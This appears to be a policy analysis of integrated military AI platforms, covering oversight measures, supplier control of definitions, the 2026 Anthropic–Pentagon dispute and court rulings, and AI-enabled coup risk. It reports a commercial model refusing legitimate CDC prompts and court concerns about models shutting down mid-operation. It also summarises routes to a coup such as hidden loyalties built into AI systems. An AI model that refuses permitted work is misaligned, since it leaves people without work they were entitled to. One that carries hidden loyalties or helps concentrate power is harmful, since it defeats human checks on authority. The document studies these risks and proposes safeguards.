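An integrated system could produce better evidence about oversight than the old tools did, because it records what its users do. These measures would show whether reviewers were catching more errors or fewer:

| Measure | Oversight has gained if | Oversight has lost if |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | It is higher than with separate tools | It falls, especially when one false record feeds every screen |
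| Review time before approval | It holds steady on busy days | It drops to seconds as the number of targets rises |
| Share of AI nominations that reviewers reject | It rises when the nominations get worse | It stays near zero whatever their quality |
| Age of the newest independent source | Reviewers see it, and old sources block approval | Nobody can tell how old the sources are |
| Results on past cases after an update | Testers find and explain changed recommendations | Updates reach users before anyone compares them |

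Testers should plant errors in the shared record as well as in individual reports. Putting a fake launcher only in the drone feed tests whether reviewers compare sources, while putting it in the shared record tests whether anyone checks sources outside the system.

Real strikes need checking too. Reviewers outside the chain of command could re-examine 300 randomly chosen approved strikes, using imagery and reports that the original staff did not have. If one approval in 100 was wrong and the reviewers could recognize every error, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. For the Iran campaign, that sample would cover about one target in 43. The Pentagon's inspector general could do this in secret and publish only the error rate, alongside the rate for a sample of strikes that staff had planned without MSS.

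## What integration changes about who holds control

Integration can concentrate control in the company that supplies the platform, the company that supplies the AI model, and the leaders at the top of the chain of command. Reducing one of these concentrations can make another worse. An audit of approved strikes would show how well reviewers judge the records they are given, but not who decided what those records can contain, who can withdraw the software that summarizes them, or how few people an order now passes through before it takes effect.

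### The platform supplier and the meaning of "ready"

A platform's ontology determines what counts as a threat or a target, and its thresholds matter as much as its categories. Suppose a division has ten battalions, with 95, 92, 90, 88, 86, 84, 82, 81, 79 and 76 percent of their vehicles in working order. If the software calls a battalion ready at 80 percent, the commander sees eight ready battalions. If an engineer raises the threshold to 85 percent, the commander sees five, though no vehicle has broken down. The new threshold may be more sensible, but whoever set it has changed which operations look possible, and an officer reading the screen may not know that anyone made a choice.

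Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, makes the fullest case that this is already a problem. He writes that contractors own the definitions inside US command platforms and can change them without notice. Software engineers with no regional or military expertise may write the categories, which then appear in briefings and become something like doctrine. In his example, a platform tuned to one adversary shows green while another moves its forces. An experienced analyst would rate the situation amber, but because the categories are proprietary, she can't show the commander where the software's assumptions differ from hers. Kamien also worries that AI coding tools may tidy up the code by merging two thresholds that officers treat differently.

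Kamien discloses that he runs a company selling intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients, so he has an interest in how the Pentagon buys such products. He gives no documented case of a supplier's definition misleading a commander, and his claim that most senior leaders assume the categories match doctrine rests on his own experience. The mechanism is still plausible, and other writers describe something similar. Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) uses that term for states' reliance on private systems to produce and interpret the knowledge behind military decisions. Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026) argues that AI moves staff from assembling the picture to interpreting it. Staff who no longer assemble the picture have fewer chances to notice a bad category.

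Palantir usually answers worries about control by saying that the customer is in charge. Louis Mosley made that case about its staff's access to European systems, and CSIS notes that the company also says its software works with many suppliers' AI models. Neither point establishes who owns the ontology or who can see how it has changed. Palantir could make a better argument from the history of MSS. Engineers designed it around the way military units worked, and officers helped to write its categories, so those categories are not simply the supplier's. But an informal process leaves nobody responsible when three programs define "readiness" in three ways, which is another of Kamien's examples.

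American law has begun to cover the definitions that military platforms use. The rules on modular open systems govern how programs connect, so two platforms can comply while each runs on private definitions. The defense policy act for fiscal 2026 therefore set up a separate structure, under the Pentagon's chief data officer, to establish baseline ontology standards. Kamien wrote that, as of March 2026, the structure had not reached the command platforms that most needed it.

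The Pentagon can also learn from an earlier attempt, *Joint Doctrine Ontology* (Morosoff, Rudnicki and colleagues, 2015), which proposed basing shared definitions on the doctrine that all the US services already follow. That effort showed the approach is difficult, because doctrine leaves room for human interpretation while software needs exact rules. Kamien suggests starting from questions commanders ask, such as whether a unit can deploy within 72 hours, and defining only what is needed to answer them.

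### The model supplier and the dispute over Claude

A language model's supplier can write limits into its contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or stop supplying new versions. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over all three in 2026. Much of the public record of their negotiations is in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most claims, but she recorded most of the facts that follow as undisputed.

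Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to put its models on classified networks, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Its terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". That autumn, as they discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy made the demand general policy, giving officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, according to Lawfare.

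Pentagon leaders argued that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

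Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law had gaps because lawmakers had not written it with AI in mind. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said the company had no objection to the operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced that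 no military contractor could do business with the company. The war with Iran began a day later, and US forces used Claude in it through MSS.

Hegseth made the designation formal in early March, under two laws. Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation and that it had become hostile through the press. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

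### Two courts, two answers

On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied one of the two procurement laws. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Nobody rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it cannot see military users' prompts and cannot change or shut down a copy of the model once the Pentagon has it. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI supplier.

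Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by a vote of two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a national-security risk in the continued use of Claude. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. It also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not from its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed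 from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

The courts applied different statutes and also disagreed about what had happened. Lin saw punishment for criticism, while the appeals majority saw a reasonable response to a supplier that insisted on limits. The majority was worried about the model's behavior as well as the contract terms. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", while Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, said she saw no evidence of malice (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Unpredictability is a fair concern, but it applies to every large language model, including those that replaced Claude.

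Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, faults Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical model reserves control over lawful uses.

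On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that the company says the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against contractors. Before that ruling, Justice Department lawyers had already told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated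 to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

### What replaced Claude

Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have named the model that replaced Claude in MSS. By May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The list comes from Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), which draws on the Pentagon's announcement. Michael had earlier complained that the department was "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised that "never again" would it depend on one model. The eight agreements partly fulfil that promise, but some of the companies mainly sell chips or cloud computing, and an agreement doesn't mean a model already works inside MSS.

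The episode suggests that a model supplier has less power over a military customer than either side implied. Anthropic's two prohibitions were contractual promises that it could not enforce technically, and it lost the customer when it refused to give them up. It had more influence through the way it built the model. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Military versions have fewer such limits, but any company that trains a model makes many choices about what the model will emphasize or decline, and users may not notice them all.

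Using several suppliers also makes it harder for each one to hold the military to its own policy, as Fudan University points out. Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under its contract, the Pentagon should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. On paper those limits resemble Anthropic's, but the two companies' terms differ in who decides when the limits apply.

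There is a good democratic case for leaving that decision with the government, because nobody elected the executives of AI companies, and a company that refuses one use for good reasons might refuse another for bad ones. But a limit of "lawful use" restrains the government only as much as the law does. An article in DefenseScoop (2026) argued that without clear rules, suppliers and the Pentagon have to negotiate the boundaries in real time. Checks on the government itself therefore matter more when suppliers have less power.

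### Fewer people between an order and its effect

One of those checks is that leaders need other people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that anyone who wanted to seize power illegally has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, enough of whom could refuse. AI that does the work of soldiers and officials would weaken this check. The paper describes several routes to a coup: a head of state could deploy AI systems loyal to one person, someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself.

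The staff figures from Scarlet Dragon give the argument some support. If each member of a targeting cell had a 1 percent chance of refusing or reporting a plainly unlawful order, independently of the others, someone in a cell of 2,000 would almost certainly do so. In a cell of 20, there would be an 82 percent chance that nobody did. The true difference is smaller because people influence one another and a commander can replace an officer who objects, but a smaller cell can still keep a secret much more easily.

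But the targeting cell is only a small part of a military operation. More than 100 aircraft took off in the first wave against Iran, each flown by a pilot or crew and fueled and armed by people on the ground. When MSS sends a strike order to an aircraft, the pilot still has to release the missile. Today's integrated software removes people who handle information much faster than it removes people who handle weapons, so on present evidence it does little to make a coup feasible in the United States.

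That could change if the weapons no longer need crews. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise the budget of a Pentagon group on autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion, according to Fudan University's summary of a Military Times report. A single platform that directed thousands of uncrewed weapons would come much closer to what the three researchers fear, whatever their makers intended.

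The legal chain of command was already narrow, running from the president to the defense secretary and then to the commanders of the combatant commands. Integration gives no leader new authority to issue orders, but it changes how well the people below can check unlawful ones in practice. Service members must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones, which they can only do if they understand what they are being asked to do. An officer who receives coordinates and a summary may have no way to tell that the purpose is illegal. An integrated system could help by letting more people see the whole operation, unless its permissions are set so that each person sees only a part.

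The United States is also a relatively easy case. In a country with a small army, a weak legislature and one national platform, the same software would remove a larger share of the people whose cooperation a leader needs. The supplier's prohibitions might matter more there than in the United States.

### Central or local command

A leader can use a platform to direct many forces only if central direction works in war. A 2025 RAND paper, *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?*, treats centralized versus decentralized command as one of four contests that AI could change, and describes pressures toward each.

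AI makes central control easier by condensing thousands of reports into something a headquarters can absorb. Commanders who can see a single truck from another continent may also be tempted to decide what happens to it. But their attention is limited. In Iran, US forces struck about 340 targets a day. A commander who spent one minute on each would need five hours and 40 minutes a day, or over 16 hours at the first day's rate of more than 1,000. Relying on the software's summaries is faster, but it makes the commander more dependent on the supplier's categories.

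AI also helps small units, which can run some tools on their own hardware when they can't reach the cloud, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect most military judgment to depend on local detail. Most likely, central commanders will gain control over air and missile campaigns, where targets are often planned in advance and communications are good, while ground units in contact with a capable enemy will keep more of their freedom. A force trained only for centralized control would struggle when the network failed.

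### How the three forecasts distribute control

The way the tools come together would affect each kind of concentration differently.

| | One platform | Many tools with common standards | Lasting fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the categories | The supplier, unless the government owns the ontology | Whoever governs the shared data model | Each service, command and supplier separately |
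| Power of an AI model supplier | High if one model does most of the work, low if the customer can change models | Limited, because applications can use different models | Low, but no common rules on use either |
| Reach of senior leaders | They can see and direct many forces through one system | They can see shared data, while services keep some control of their tools | They depend on staffs and briefings at each level |
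| Who might stop a bad order | Fewer people, all looking at one record | Staffs working in several systems | Many people, each with a partial view |

In this comparison, common standards spread control most evenly, provided the government controls the data model. That condition could easily fail, since in NGC2, for example, Anduril runs the layer every other supplier depends on.

Keeping military AI tools separate looks safest against a coup, but it also weakens civilian control in some ways. When each service has its own records, an elected government learns what its forces are doing largely from briefings those forces prepare. Separate records can also leave no one responsible for an out-of-date entry in one office's database.

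A common platform could improve on this. The defense secretary could look at the same map as the commander, and an inspector general or a congressional committee could ask for every strike approved within 200 meters of a school, with the names of the approving officers. That would make accountability much clearer, but it would require the Pentagon to give outsiders access, and recently it has disclosed less. If only the people recorded in the platform's logs can read them, the logs add to those people's control and do little to check it. A former military official told Vincent that "transparency is a must" for systems as important as Maven.

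### Safeguards, and how to tell if they work

Kamien proposes a Joint Ontology Board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars to approve definitions and thresholds for the categories. Every change would be recorded so that others could review and reverse it. He also wants entries such as "military facility" to expire, after which staff must check the site again before using the entry in an operation. This safeguard addresses the kind of error officials described at Minab, but Kamien argues that the military can require expiry dates only if the government, not the supplier, controls the ontology.

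The Pentagon could test such a board in a week. On Monday, the board would change the threshold for "ready" without the supplier's help. On Friday, it would check whether MSS and the services' own systems all show the same new number of ready battalions. If some still show eight when the new threshold gives five, the government does not yet control its own definitions.

Michael's promise about AI models needs a similar drill. Every quarter, testers could run 1,000 past cases through two models from different companies and compare the recommendations, then switch one command to the backup model for a few days. The promise would hold if the command kept working at nearly its usual speed. If only one model were approved and connected, the Pentagon would still depend on one company, however many it had contracts with.

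Limits on use are harder, because the obvious safeguards conflict. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers and governments to adopt rules against AI systems helping with coups, and to check systems for hidden loyalties. Hegseth's strategy directs officials to prefer models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The two are compatible in principle, since a coup is not lawful. But a model that refuses unlawful orders has to identify them, and a mistaken refusal in combat could lead to deaths, which is the danger the appeals court had in mind. Congress could reduce the conflict by writing the prohibitions into law, so that they would apply to every supplier and no company could add or drop them on its own.

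People, rather than the model, could also provide the check. Any use of a command platform inside the United States could require approval from two officials in separate chains of command, with the log going automatically to the inspector general and the congressional defense committees. Fudan University lists records that would help investigators anywhere, including which data a recommendation drew on, how confident the model was, and who changed a safety setting. All of this needs staff, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing weapons and assessing the risk to civilians.

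An unannounced drill would give the best evidence on whether people still act as a check. With the weapons disconnected, organizers would send a plainly unlawful order through the integrated platform and through a staff that uses separate tools. They would count how many steps the order passed before someone stopped it, and record whether the refusal reached anyone outside the chain of command. If the order regularly got further through the integrated staff, commanders should put people back into the process, even if that slows it down.
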